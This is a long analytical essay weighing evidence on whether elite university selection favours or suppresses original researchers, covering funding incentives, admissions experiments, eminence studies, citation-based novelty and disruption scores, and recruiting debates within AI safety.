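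When Shan and Zölitz surveyed students again one to four years later, the effects of conscientious and competitive peers remained, but the effect of open-minded peers seemed to have faded. Over a whole degree, elite students might therefore pick up from one another more lasting diligence and competitiveness than curiosity. This is the best experimental support for Deresiewicz's view of what college does, though it comes from 42 percent of the students on one course, all of whom had chosen to join a group.

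### When the funder forgives failure

If students play safe because of what they stand to lose, they should take more risks when they have less to lose. The best evidence comes from mid-career biologists. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, with similar scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States.

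The two funders treat early failure very differently:

| | HHMI investigators | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| What it funds | A person, who may change direction freely | A project with defined results |
| Length | Five years, usually renewed at least once | Often only three years |
| First review | Lenient, and mainly interested in whether the scientist has started risky new work | Unforgiving of failure |
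| Evidence at review | The scientist's five best papers and a short plan | A long list of achievements |
| If support ends | Two more years of funding to find another source | No similar cushion |

Azoulay and colleagues begin with a scientist who ignored these incentives. In 1980 Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them, but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working, and strongly advised him to drop it. Most scientists in his position would presumably have taken the advice, but Capecchi put nearly all his effort into the third project, knowing he would lose his funding if he had nothing to show in time. It worked, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

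The study followed the work of 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 until 2006, according to the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' blog post about it, *make better science less limits longer time* (2009). Because HHMI appoints people who are already doing very well, the researchers compared them with NIH-funded scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, rather than with ordinary grant-holders. They gave most weight to the prize-winners whose records made them look like candidates for HHMI, and compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments.

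HHMI scientists published 39 percent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 percent more papers in the top 1 percent by citations. They also had 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment. The subject keywords on their papers were more novel and differed more from those on their earlier work, and a wider range of journals cited the papers.

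The scientists published 39 percent more papers, so they would have had about 39 percent more flops if nothing else had changed. The proportion of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the proportion that became major hits rose by about two-fifths (1.96 / 1.39 = 1.41). Azoulay and colleagues see the flops as evidence of riskier research, but a larger budget or better students might produce the same pattern without more risk-taking. The keywords are stronger evidence that the scientists explored new topics.

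HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, and it may have picked people who were about to do something unusual anyway. Its name could also have attracted citations, and its annual meetings put investigators in touch with other excellent scientists. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and can only partly rule them out, so the figures probably overstate the effect of patient funding alone.

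Even so, the study suggests that at least some successful competitors play safe because they have correctly understood the incentives, which is a rival explanation for the behaviour Deresiewicz describes. All these scientists had got through many rounds of competition for university places, jobs, prizes and grants. If such contests left only people who were unable to depart from a plan, a more forgiving funder would have made little difference to their choice of topics. Like the students Brooks describes, an NIH-funded scientist approaching a renewal has reason to fear a single failure.

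According to Manso's theoretical work, on which the study builds, an employer who wants people to explore has to tolerate early failure, so that they don't lose their jobs for trying something new, and reward long-term success, so that they don't take it easy. Prompt feedback helps too, because it stops people from spending years on a hopeless idea. A research organisation that hired unconventional people and then judged them on their first year's publications would probably get conventional work from them. If AI safety grants are short and depend on quick results, they may be causing some of the caution that people in the field blame on universities.

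The evidence is weaker for 21-year-olds. HHMI's scientists already had laboratories, reputations and a good sense of which risks were worth taking, and many had probably wanted to try something new for years. A student who has never chosen a research problem may not know what to do with five years of freedom.

### Adding creativity to the admissions test

Selection is harder to study in this way, because universities rarely change their admissions criteria and then follow the students they admit. The psychologist Robert Sternberg came closest to such a study. *WICS* (Sternberg, Bonney and colleagues, 2012) argues that memory and analysis may be enough for top marks in science courses but probably not for outstanding research, because researchers also have to come up with ideas and persuade funders and journals to accept them. Sternberg and his co-authors believe that tests such as the SAT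 largely miss these abilities.

Sternberg's Rainbow Project tried to measure creative and practical skills. He began it at Yale with money from the College Board, the organisation behind the SAT. Cavanagh (2003), in *Researchers Call SAT Alternative Better Predictor of College Success*, describes the first trial. In 2001, 1,007 volunteers at two high schools, five community colleges and eight four-year colleges took a test lasting about three hours. They wrote captions for New Yorker cartoons and two stories, with 15 minutes for each story and a list of titles to choose from. According to the Sun Journal, the titles included "The Octopus's Sneakers" and "35,381". Judges scored the stories for originality, complexity, descriptiveness and how evocative they were. A practical section asked, for example, how best to deal with a rude and lazy colleague.

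In *The Rainbow Project* (2006), the main report on the trial, Sternberg and colleagues accept that the SAT predicts college performance well but say there is room for improvement. They report that the new test substantially improved predictions of first-year grades, and that its scores differed less between ethnic groups than SAT scores do. The second result matters to any recruiter who worries that elite selection overlooks talented people from some backgrounds. If creative and practical tasks predict college performance and produce smaller gaps, a university could use them to widen its intake without admitting students who will struggle.

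Paul Sackett, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, admired the aim but told Cavanagh that the claims were overstated. He had two technical objections:

- The prediction study relied mainly on 793 first-year college students, who had already passed some kind of selection.
- Colleges grade differently, and he thought the analysis had not allowed for this enough.

The first objection is important because colleges had admitted many of these students partly on their SAT scores, which narrows the spread of those scores and weakens their correlation with grades (range restriction). If the scores varied half as much as among all applicants, a true correlation of 0.5 would shrink to 0.28. No college had selected anyone on cartoon captions, so the new test's correlation would shrink less, and some of its advantage could come from the choice of sample. Sternberg replied that the volunteers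 were diverse and included high-school and community-college students, and that his team had adjusted for differences in grading. Including community-college students does help, since many community colleges admit almost anyone, but the high-school students had no college grades to predict.

Sackett also asked whether the test would still measure creativity once applicants could attend "two-day workshops aimed at writing cartoon captions". Sternberg answered that judges reward novelty, so a student who repeated a coached answer would score badly. That works against memorised answers, but a tutor could also teach the kind of surprise judges tend to like. The volunteers in 2001 had no reason to prepare, so their results can't show whether the test would still measure creativity after coaching.

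A more basic problem for measuring originality is that the trial judged creative tasks by how well they predicted first-year grades, which depend heavily on conscientiousness. A task that identified brilliant but erratic students might predict grades badly and so look like a failure. To find out whether the test selects original people, Sternberg would have had to follow the volunteers for a decade or two and see what they produced.

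### The Tufts trial

Tufts University, where Sternberg became dean of arts and sciences, tried a similar approach in real admissions. Its Kaleidoscope project added questions designed to bring out creative, practical and wise thinking. Lee Coffin, the dean of undergraduate admissions, told Education Week (2008) that answers depend on the questions. An applicant asked about their summer might write something terrific or terrible, he said, but the question doesn't necessarily draw out creativity.

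Sternberg and colleagues report that students whom Tufts admitted for these broader skills did as well as their classmates, and that the ratings did not show the usual differences between ethnic groups. The ratings also helped predict who would take part in leadership and civic activities. This suggests that a selective university can give weight to creativity without its students' work getting worse, but it doesn't show that the students were more original than those Tufts would otherwise have chosen. Being active on campus is also much the same quality that Deresiewicz complains admissions already over-reward.

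Tufts's entering class became more ethnically diverse, but Coffin said it was hard to tell whether Kaleidoscope was responsible, because the university had also increased financial aid and was moving towards admitting students regardless of their ability to pay. A fairer test would score all applicants on the new questions, use the scores to decide only a random half of the close cases, and compare the two halves years later. Pinker's proposal to fill some places by lottery would allow similar comparisons as a side effect, since the losers would be as good as the winners on average.

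### Recruiting people who skip college

Some recruiters have gone further and tried to do without elite universities. The Thiel Fellowship, which the investor Peter Thiel announced in 2010, pays young people to leave or skip college and work on something of their own, usually a company. Its best-known alumni include Vitalik Buterin, who proposed the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and Dylan Field, who co-founded the design-software company Figma, which went public in 2025. Palantir, a data-analysis company Thiel co-founded, also started a Meritocracy Fellowship in 2025 for school-leavers not enrolled at a university.

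Neither programme has a control group, so successful alumni can't show that skipping college makes people more original. Thiel's selectors look for exceptional young people, who might have founded the same companies after graduating, or after dropping out without his help. Fellows also receive money, publicity and introductions to investors, which could also have contributed to their success. A list of famous alumni leaves out everyone whose project failed, and even a complete list would need a comparison group, ideally finalists who narrowly missed a fellowship.

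The fellowships also overlap with the elite pool. Field left Brown, an Ivy League university, to take his, and Palantir asked applicants for test scores that would be respectable at such a university. Someone with those scores who turns down college has still passed much of the same filter. Turning down college is unusual and may be a good sign of independence, but it could also reflect a rich family's safety net or a wish to work for a famous company. Both programmes are mainly about starting or joining companies, so they offer little guidance on who will do original research.

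## What graduates go on to achieve and publish

Much of the research on how eminent people did at school starts with people who became eminent and looks back at their grades. Like a list of the Thiel Fellowship's famous alumni, it doesn't show how likely a student with a given record is to do original work, or how that likelihood compares with other students'. A recruiter needs to know both. Whether an elite university causes its graduates' success is a separate question, and it matters less to someone who is only deciding where to recruit.

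### Eminent people with ordinary grades

In 1958 the psychologist Liam Hudson published a note in Nature on the degree classes of Fellows of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. Francis Hooton, an ecology research intern at the University of Glasgow, later examined the qualifications of almost 300 experimental scientists who became Fellows, some of them in the nineteenth century. Only 54 percent had a first, the highest class of degree, according to Times Higher Education's *Many top scientists did not have a first, says study* (2016). Another 18 percent had a third or worse, and one in ten had no degree. Hooton recommended that funders reconsider how they select PhD students.

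These percentages mean little without the base rate, which is the share of all comparable graduates who got firsts. Of the 90 Fellows with degrees, 54 (60 percent) had firsts. Suppose that 10 percent of all science graduates in those years got one. A graduate with a first would then have been 13.5 times as likely as any other graduate to become a Fellow. But if 60 percent of the people who went on to research careers had firsts, degree class made no difference to a researcher's chance of becoming a Fellow. Both could easily be true. The comparison among researchers is relevant to Hooton's advice about PhD places. Critics of elite admissions need the comparison among all graduates, because admissions officers choose from everybody.

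Donald MacKinnon's study of creative architects did include a comparison group of technically skilled but less original architects. According to Architectural Record, his institute at Berkeley set out in 1958 to examine 40 of the most creative architects then living or working in the United States. Vartanian (2017) considers the work on architects one of the institute's best-known contributions. Hot Air's *What straight-A students get wrong* (2018) quotes MacKinnon's remark that the creative architects had earned "about a B average" in college. They could do A work in courses that interested them, and were willing to do no work in the others.

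These are the students Deresiewicz imagined at second-tier colleges. But the remark gives only the creative architects' average, so it can't show that less original architects had better grades. Most of the creative architects must have been students between the wars, when professors gave far fewer A's than they do now, so a B average may well have put them in the upper half of the class. The unevenness of their grades is more interesting because, if it does distinguish creative people, a recruiter could learn something by looking at a candidate's best few courses instead of the average.

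In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton asked whether creative people can have too much education. Bakadesuyo's *How much education did the greatest creative geniuses of all time need?* (2012) describes one of his samples, which contained more than 300 creators born between 1450 and 1850, including Galileo, Rembrandt and Beethoven. Simonton measured their eminence by the space they occupied in reference works, and found that it rose with formal education up to a point and then fell. A later book chapter, *Big-C Versus Little-c Creativity*, puts the typical peak at about the last year of an undergraduate degree.

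Everyone in that sample was eminent, so the curve compares very famous creators with slightly less famous ones. It leaves out the millions of people who had the same education and created nothing that anyone remembers. Research doctorates hardly existed for most of those four centuries, so the right-hand side of the curve is a poor guide to modern science. The curve also measures how much education people had, not how selective their university was. For example, someone who leaves Harvard in the final year is near the top of Simonton's curve and also belongs to the elite pool.

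### The valedictorians

Karen Arnold's study had a much better design because it followed people forwards in time. The Heights, Boston College's student newspaper, reports that Terry Denny, an education professor at the University of Illinois, was going to high-school graduations to profile each valedictorian (usually the student with the highest grades) when Arnold, then a graduate student, offered to help. For 14 years, they followed 81 people who had graduated in 1981.

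According to Quartz, 90 percent of the valedictorians worked in professions and 40 percent had reached the highest tier of their fields, but none were visionaries. Arnold was less dramatic in The Christian Science Monitor's *Study Tracks Success of High School Valedictorians*, saying that some were brilliant, "but by no means all", and that perseverance and focus had mattered more to their academic success than IQ. That fits the earlier evidence that grades reward conscientiousness.

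The absence of visionaries among the 81 valedictorians is weak support for the critics because the sample is far too small. Suppose that one adult in 10,000 counts as a visionary and that valedictorians are 20 times as likely as other people to become one. The expected number among 81 valedictorians would be 0.16, so a study like this would find none about 85 percent of the time. With 95 percent confidence, the result rules out only rates above about one visionary in 28 valedictorians, which were already implausible. The valedictorians were also only about 32 when the study ended.

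Arnold's work became widely known in 2017, when the science blogger Eric Barker used it in a book to argue that top students rarely achieve great things. Gifted Challenges (2017), a blog about gifted children, objected to the headlines that followed, including one that class valedictorians don't become millionaires, and the objection seems fair. Most valedictorians also come from ordinary schools and never attend a highly selective university, so even a much larger version of the study would describe people who get high grades, only some of whom elite universities would admit.

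### Early test scores and later patents

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which Pinker cited in his reply to Deresiewicz, followed people chosen by test scores alone. It gave the SAT, a test for 17-year-olds, to children of about 12 or 13 who were already very good at mathematics. In *Contrasting Intellectual Patterns Predict Creativity in the Arts and Sciences* (2007), Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 participants, all in the top 1 percent of ability, more than 25 years after they took the test. Participants with higher total scores had more creative accomplishments. The difference between their mathematics and verbal scores helped predict the kind of accomplishment, such as a patent or a published novel.

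A year later, in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, Park, Lubinski and Benbow tested whether high scorers publish more only because they go further in education, which gives them more opportunities to publish. They grouped 1,586 participants by highest degree (bachelor's, master's or doctorate). Within each group, people with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication in adulthood.

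This is good evidence that tests remain informative among very able people. A test meant for 17-year-olds spreads out the scores of 13-year-olds, so the researchers largely avoided the range restriction that hides such differences among students at elite universities. If admissions officers used such scores alone, they would apparently favour people who later invent and publish.

Many patents and publications are routine, however, so they are only a modest sign of originality. This project is also hard to compare with Arnold's because the two measured different outcomes. A valedictorian with three patents at 32 would count as a success in this project but might not count as a visionary in Arnold's. Taken at face value, the two projects suggest that test scores are a better sign of creative work than grades, but researchers would have to apply the same standard to both groups to establish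 that.

In a 2024 study of about 26,000 extremely successful Americans in 30 groups, Jonathan Wai and colleagues found that roughly half had attended one of 34 elite institutions. Only a few percent of American students go to these places, so their graduates were heavily overrepresented. But many of the groups consist of people such as chief executives, judges and politicians. The boards, presidents and voters who choose them may well prefer someone conventional. So a high share of Harvard graduates among company heads is compatible with what Deresiewicz says about Harvard.

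Creative and managerial success may therefore need separate treatment. In an early study summarised in Simonton, *Select Publication Abstracts*, Simonton ranked historical creators and leaders separately. Creators' eminence again rose and then fell with more education, while leaders' eminence fell steadily. The more consistent decline among leaders is odd if long schooling makes people too conventional to create anything. Perhaps kings and generals inherited or won their positions without needing a degree. Either way, the data give no sign that education suits managers and harms creators.

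### How to score a paper for novelty and disruption

Publication records cover millions of people, including those who never became famous, and let researchers score the work itself. The two best-known scores use citations differently. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Innovation by Displacement*, calculated both for about 41 million papers.

The novelty score looks backwards, at what a paper cites. Most sociology papers cite other sociology journals, so a paper that cites a sociology journal alongside a physics journal has combined unusual sources. For every pair of journals in a paper's reference list, the researchers count how often papers cite the two together. They compare this with the number they would expect if they shuffled the references at random:

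$$z = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

A low z means a rare pair. The paper's score comes from the pair at the 10th percentile of z, so it reflects the more unusual combinations in the list. Li and colleagues reverse the sign, so higher scores mean more novelty. A score below zero means even this fairly unusual pair is more common than expected by chance.

The disruption score looks forwards, at what later papers cite. If a paper replaces the work it built on, later researchers should cite it and stop citing the older work. The score is

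$$D = \frac{N_a - N_b}{N_a + N_b + N_c}$$

where $N_a$ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_b$ the number that cite both, and $N_c$ the number that cite only the references. Suppose 20 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 970 cite only the older work. The score is (20 − 10) / 1,000, or 0.01. The possible range runs from −1 to +1, but most papers are close to zero, and anything above 0.02 is in the top 5 percent.

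Li and colleagues checked whether disruption scores match scientists' judgments. They used an earlier survey in which 20 researchers from nine disciplines had named 190 papers, some that departed sharply from earlier work and others that developed it. A randomly chosen paper of the first kind had a higher disruption score than one of the second kind about 83 percent of the time, which is respectable for a formula that doesn't use the papers' content.

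Neither score fully measures originality. Zhao and Zhang (2025), in *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers*, call a paper novel if it differs from what people already know, but original only if it also stimulates later research. Novelty scores therefore measure only part of originality. Disruption scores come closer to measuring the effect on later research, but they can miss a useful new idea that adds to old ones without replacing them. Zhao and Zhang add that asking experts is the only generally accepted way to score novelty across disciplines.

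### Novel papers are usually less disruptive

One might expect the two scores to rise together. Li and colleagues found the opposite. In every broad field and period and for every team size they examined, papers with more novel references tended to be less disruptive. These are some of the papers that the surveyed scientists named most often as disruptive:

| Paper | Work it mainly displaced | Disruption | Novelty |
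|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and Crick on DNA (1953) | Pauling and Corey's rival structure | 0.96 | 0.71 |
| Turing on computable numbers (1936) | Gödel on undecidable propositions | 0.71 | −13.75 |
| Watts and Strogatz on small-world networks (1998) | Milgram on the small-world problem | 0.53 | 46.09 |
| Kirkpatrick and colleagues on simulated annealing (1983) | Metropolis and colleagues' algorithm | 0.29 | 17.36 |
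| Nash on non-cooperative games (1951) | Von Neumann and Morgenstern | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Alan Turing's paper laid the foundations of computer science, yet its seven references were conventional for a young logician. He took on the central problem of his own field and answered it in terms of machines. Li and colleagues think this is typical, because a new idea has to do the same job better to replace an old one, and so usually comes from the same topic. Combining distant ideas tends to produce something that does a new job and leaves the old ideas in place. Their example is a microwave oven with a television in it, which would be new but would replace neither.

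Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The survey asked for disruptive papers, so we would expect disruption to identify the winners better than novelty does. Calling Turing's paper conventional also depends on treating zero as the dividing line. The average highly cited theory paper in the same data scores −39.9, so Turing's references were fairly unusual by that standard, although a few extreme papers may pull that average down. The small-world paper, by Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz, is in the top 1 percent for both disruption and novelty, so a paper can clearly be both.

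Li and colleagues also tested whether the correlation merely reflects two kinds of scientist, those who combine fields and those who attack dominant ideas. They compared 2,461 pairs of versions of the same work, such as a conference paper and the journal article that followed. When the later version had more novel references, it tended to be less disruptive. On average, a 10-point increase in novelty went with a 0.009 drop in disruption. That drop is small, but it is almost half the distance from zero to the top 5 percent of disruption scores.

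They conclude that the two scores are in tension even within one piece of work. Another explanation is that authors add references when they revise. One paper in the sample went from 11 references to 47. The longer the list, the more likely a later paper is to cite at least one of the same sources, which lowers the disruption score even if the idea hasn't changed. Li and colleagues checked a different measure of novelty, but a longer list would lower the disruption score whichever novelty measure they used.

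The correlation causes trouble for anyone who claims that one group of graduates is "more original" than another. If people from one university like to connect distant fields and people from another keep working at one hard problem, each group will win on one score. Other differences can produce the same effect:

- Among highly cited papers, those that introduce methods average 0.032 on disruption, compared with 0.013 for theories, but theories have more novel references.
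- Small teams write more disruptive papers than large ones.
- The number of highly novel papers has grown quickly since 1965, while the number of highly disruptive ones has stayed about the same, so younger graduates may look more novel and less disruptive than older ones.

A fair comparison would therefore match graduates by field, period, team size and kind of work, and report both scores. It would also need to follow papers for a long time, because disruptive papers tend to attract attention much later than novel ones.

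The choice of score also matters for a preparadigmatic field. Disruption measures whether work displaces a dominant idea, and a field without a paradigm may have no dominant idea. A useful contribution there could look like Franklin's theory of electricity, which gave rival schools something to agree on. Nobody has shown that either score would identify such work.

### Prestige helps ideas spread

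Disruption depends on who cites a paper, and researchers may pay more attention to papers from famous places. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, studied one way this could happen in computer science. Universities hire professors who trained elsewhere and bring their research topics with them. Eighteen of the 205 departments that award doctorates in the subject in the United States and Canada had trained half of all the professors. Twelve percent of professors worked at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them.

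Morgan and colleagues first checked whether topics spread between departments through hiring. They searched the titles of 200,476 publications for five topics, including quantum computing and deep learning, and found 241 cases in which a department first took up a topic. In 88 of these (37 percent), the department had hired someone who already worked on it. Hiring explained more cases than chance would for every topic except deep learning, which spread so widely that many existing professors took it up on their own.

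They then simulated how an idea might spread through the hiring network. Each idea started in one department, and every department that adopted it had a fixed chance of passing it to each department that had hired its graduates. Better ideas had a higher chance of being passed on. Ideas from prestigious departments spread further than equally good ideas from elsewhere. This advantage was largest for weak ideas, because the best ones reached most of the network wherever they began.

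The fitted formula implies that an idea from a department in the fifth decile needs roughly 6.6 times the chance of transmission to spread as far as one from the top decile. The simulation behind this estimate assumes ideas spread only through hiring, so the real disadvantage is probably smaller. Letting ideas also jump between departments at random helped the least prestigious universities a little but left most of the gap.

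Extra attention would distort the disruption score as well. In the earlier example, a paper scored 0.01 because few people cited it compared with the older work. If the fame of its authors' university tripled the paper's citations and nothing else changed, the numbers would be 60, 30 and 970. The score would rise to 0.028, moving the paper into the top 5 percent even though its idea was the same. Citations, prizes and places in reference works probably all overstate the originality of elite graduates for this reason. Novelty scores avoid the problem because they use only what a paper contains when it is published.

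### Independence from star researchers

If conformity reduces originality, researchers who follow leading figures should produce less original work than those who don't. Kelty, Baten and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Don't follow the leader*, using papers from the journals of the American Physical Society. They classed 303 of 292,394 authors as superstars, the top 0.1 percent by h-index, a measure that combines papers and citations. They measured a paper's innovation by counting the pairs of terms that its abstract was the first to combine.

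Researchers who cited superstars most often received about 40 percent more citations per paper than those who cited them least, but their papers were 8 percent more similar to one another. When Kelty and colleagues excluded papers coauthored with a superstar, authors who relied more on superstars were less innovative.

They also compared two kinds of young researcher. "Early collaborators" wrote at least half of their papers with a superstar in their first five years. "Early innovators" neither worked with superstars nor cited them, and were in the top 10 percent for innovation over the same period. The early innovators remained more innovative for the rest of their careers. When papers written with superstars are excluded, they also published more than the early collaborators and received about as many citations per paper.

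The comparison is uneven because Kelty and colleagues chose one group for being innovative and the other for whom its members worked with. Some of the early collaborators may have been just as innovative at the start, and a fair test would compare those people with the early innovators. Leaving out the joint papers could also remove the collaborators' best ideas. Still, the results suggest that innovation in the first few years tends to last, which is useful to anyone who can read a candidate's early work.

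The superstars scored about ten times as high on innovation as other authors, which doesn't fit the idea that they succeeded by conforming. Kelty and colleagues didn't report where any of these people had studied, so we can't tell from their results whether elite graduates are more likely to be superstars or followers.

Researchers can also show independence by working on problems outside their own field. In *Science and Technology Advance through Surprise*, Shi and Evans (2019) built a model that predicts which combinations of topics and journals will appear in next year's papers, and treated improbable combinations as novel. Of nearly 20 million biomedical papers, those with the most improbable combinations of both were about five times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10 percent most cited in their year.

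Authors with varied careers and teams from several fields were more likely to produce such papers, but the strongest predictor was the distance between the authors' backgrounds and the audience they wrote for. When that distance was greatest, papers were 3.5 times as likely as a random paper to be hits. So physicists who solve a problem for biologists may do better than a team that mixes the two. Like Kuhn's remark about newcomers, this is a reason for a young field to recruit outsiders, whether or not they are unconventional.

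Shi and Evans seem to contradict Li and colleagues, who found that disruptive work usually stays close to the researchers' own field, mostly because the two studies define success differently. Shi and Evans counted citations, which novel papers gain quickly, while Li and colleagues looked for papers that displace older ones.

### Novelty in doctoral theses

Doctoral theses are a better test of universities, because nearly every new researcher writes one and the author has usually had little time to become famous. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *The prominent and heterogeneous gender disparities in scientific novelty*, examined 279,424 American biomedical theses from 1980 to 2016. They mainly compared men and women, but they also recorded the type of university.

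A program picked out the genes, diseases, drugs and other biological items in each thesis's title and abstract. A language model trained on biomedical papers then estimated how closely related each pair was, and Liu and colleagues called the least related 10 percent of pairs novel. Of the theses, 59 percent contained at least one such pair.

Theses from outside the most research-intensive universities, known as R1, were less likely to contain a novel pair. Their odds were about 0.74 times those of R1 theses, after allowing for factors such as the year, thesis length and the adviser's experience. If 60 percent of R1 theses contained a novel pair, about 52 or 53 percent of comparable theses elsewhere would. On a bell curve, that is a difference of about 0.19 standard deviations in favour of R1 universities, whereas the critics' argument requires a difference in favour of the others.

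Part of the difference may arise because abstracts that name more genes and drugs contain more pairs, and so have more chances to include a rare one. Liu and colleagues also measured the share of pairs in each thesis that were novel, which removes most of this problem. The gap in this share was much smaller, with roughly 8.5 percent of pairs novel in R1 theses and 7.8 percent in theses from the least research-intensive universities. Another reason for caution about the measure is that theses listed under more than one subject had less than half the odds of containing a novel pair, although Liu and colleagues had expected interdisciplinary work to be more novel.

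The differences almost vanished among the highest-scoring theses. Around the middle of the distribution, theses from other universities scored clearly lower than R1 theses. At the 90th percentile, theses from the second tier of research universities scored the same as R1 theses, and those from the remaining universities were only 0.3 percentage points behind. If the measure captures any part of originality, the most novel young researchers at ordinary universities are about as novel as those at the leading ones.

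R1 is a broad category that includes many large state universities, and R1 universities produced nearly three-quarters of the theses for which Liu and colleagues had full information. We can therefore learn little from these results about Harvard, and nothing about where the students took their first degrees. R1 theses were more likely to contain a novel pair (60 percent, against 52.5 percent of the others), but about a quarter of all the novel theses would still come from outside R1 universities. A recruiter who visited only R1 campuses would reach most of the students who wrote novel theses, but one who visited only the dozen most famous would miss a great many.

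### Where life records and publication records agree

Both kinds of record show that strong early performance and original work can go together. The children with the highest mathematics scores were later the most likely to patent and publish, and theses from research-intensive universities were slightly more novel than others. We would not expect either result if academic selection removed original people.

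They also give some support to the idea that originality comes from following one's own interests. MacKinnon's architects ignored courses that bored them, Kelty's early innovators ignored the superstars, and Capecchi bet his grant on the project his reviewers disliked. None of this requires a poor academic record, since a straight-A student can later be just as selective about which problems to work on.

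The studies appear to disagree about education, but they look at different parts of the distribution. Hooton's Fellows and Simonton's creators include many people with weak degrees or none, while the thesis data slightly favour the leading research universities. Strong universities could have more novel researchers on average and still have no advantage among the most exceptional, which is what Liu and colleagues found at the 90th percentile. Biographers write about exceptional people, so it is natural that their subjects have varied educational backgrounds.

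Eminence has the same bias as citations, so the older life records are less independent than they seem. Shi and Evans found that Nobel-winning papers combined very surprising topics but cited a less surprising mix of journals than the average paper. If prize committees prefer new ideas that draw on a familiar mix of sources, someone who creates a subject between two established fields may never appear in a study of laureates or Fellows. A preparadigmatic field may depend on such people, and recruiters can't learn where those people went to college from studies of eminent scientists.

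## Testimony and recruiting data from AI safety

Organisations that hire AI safety researchers could test much of the argument with their own records, since they know where their applicants studied and can see how their recruits turn out, but few have tried. The evidence from inside the field is mostly recruiters' opinions, plus some interviews with employers and one detailed analysis of how a training programme picks its fellows.

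### The argument about elitism

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, supplies much of AI safety's money and many of its people. In 2022 two of its members examined the movement's preference for hiring and funding people from top universities and companies. They thought this preference selects for ambition, problem-solving, self-discipline, academic ability, social power and access to money. They thought it ignores or selects against altruism, critical thinking, willingness to take risks, and agency, the movement's term for acting without waiting for instructions.

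This is close to Deresiewicz's portrait, and it is equally a matter of opinion. The two writers measured none of these traits and invited readers to suggest changes to the list.

They still thought elite credentials were useful for choosing senior staff and co-founders, but not for entry-level jobs. One reply was that this is backwards. A recruiter knows little about a 21-year-old, so a university's judgement is useful, whereas a 35-year-old has done work that the recruiter can examine. Suppose job performance has a correlation of 0.2 with university prestige and 0.6 with track record, and prestige and track record have a correlation of 0.3 with each other. If the recruiter knows only the university, prestige should get a weight of 0.2 in predicting performance. Once the recruiter has also seen the track record, that weight should fall to 0.02.

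Someone who had helped screen perhaps 10,000 applicants for more than 50 jobs at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, had noticed no correlation between an elite background and doing well on the test tasks, getting hired or succeeding in the job. A colleague was surprised, because five of the 12 people on the team that studied the long-term future had attended universities such as Yale, Oxford and Cambridge, and two more were borderline cases. If an elite background made no difference to hiring, about half the applicants must have had one too.

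The first speaker then admitted that nobody had run an analysis, because Rethink Priorities didn't collect the data. The speaker instead counted the research and executive staff and found that 13 of the 41 (32 percent) had studied or done postdoctoral work at one of the world's top 25 universities. The speaker conceded that this might undercut the original claim, but still doubted that favouring such people would improve hiring.

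In a 2019 survey of effective altruists, 22 percent of those who named their university had attended one in the top 20. If Rethink Priorities had hired at random from a similar group, about nine of its 41 staff would have had elite backgrounds, with roughly a one in ten chance of 13 or more. The staff count also used a longer list of universities and included postdoctoral work, which raises the figure. The data are therefore consistent with a modest advantage for elite applicants or none. Scores on the test tasks would be much better evidence, because graders can mark the tasks without knowing where applicants studied.

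### Wentworth's case for a stronger filter

Wentworth (2024) makes almost the opposite complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He thinks the field recruits too many ordinary students and needs people who have passed a harder filter. He starts from the claim that most alignment researchers work on problems because they are easy, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. He doesn't argue for this claim in the essay, and he apologises to the researchers he criticises.

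He explains the pattern with two imaginary newcomers, both computer science graduates from a mid-tier university. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even if something has tampered with the sensors people use to check on it. She learns why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides of a question for a person to judge. He produces some small results and feels he is making progress, so he stays and funders keep paying him. His results are easy to see, although it is hard to measure whether his work makes advanced AI safer.

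Suppose 100 people start on the hard problem and 100 on the easy one, and at each renewal funders renew 20 percent of grants for the hard problem and 70 percent for the easy one. After three renewals, about 34 people are still working on the easy problem and probably one or none on the hard one. This would happen even if all 200 were equally able and independent-minded. A more patient funder, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute was for biologists, would keep more people like Alice, wherever they had studied.

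Wentworth thinks companies choose between safety theories in a similar way. If one adviser says alignment is incompatible with racing to build powerful AI, and another leaves some room for racing, the head of an AI company will tend to adopt the second adviser's view.

He doesn't think selection explains everything, because newcomers also avoid hard problems on their own. His third character, Carol, briefly wonders how to supervise an AI system without trustworthy sensors, sees nowhere to start, and flinches away to something easier. She may tell herself that an easier version of the problem is still useful, or that future AI systems will solve the hard part. He thinks she usually doesn't bother with a reason, because the people around her treat her work as useful. This is conformity in the sense used here, but it comes from her colleagues rather than from how she got into college.

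Wentworth mainly blames recruitment through effective altruism's student groups, which he thinks bring in "pretty standard STEM majors from pretty standard schools" who lack the skill to work out how to approach the central problems. He would recruit people with roughly the technical level of a physics postdoc (a researcher on a temporary contract after a PhD), and he thinks they should form a community mostly separate from the current field. He doesn't insist on a PhD, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He later explained that he values physicists more for how much applied mathematics they know than for raw intelligence, because that knowledge lets them notice when an alignment problem resembles something they have seen before.

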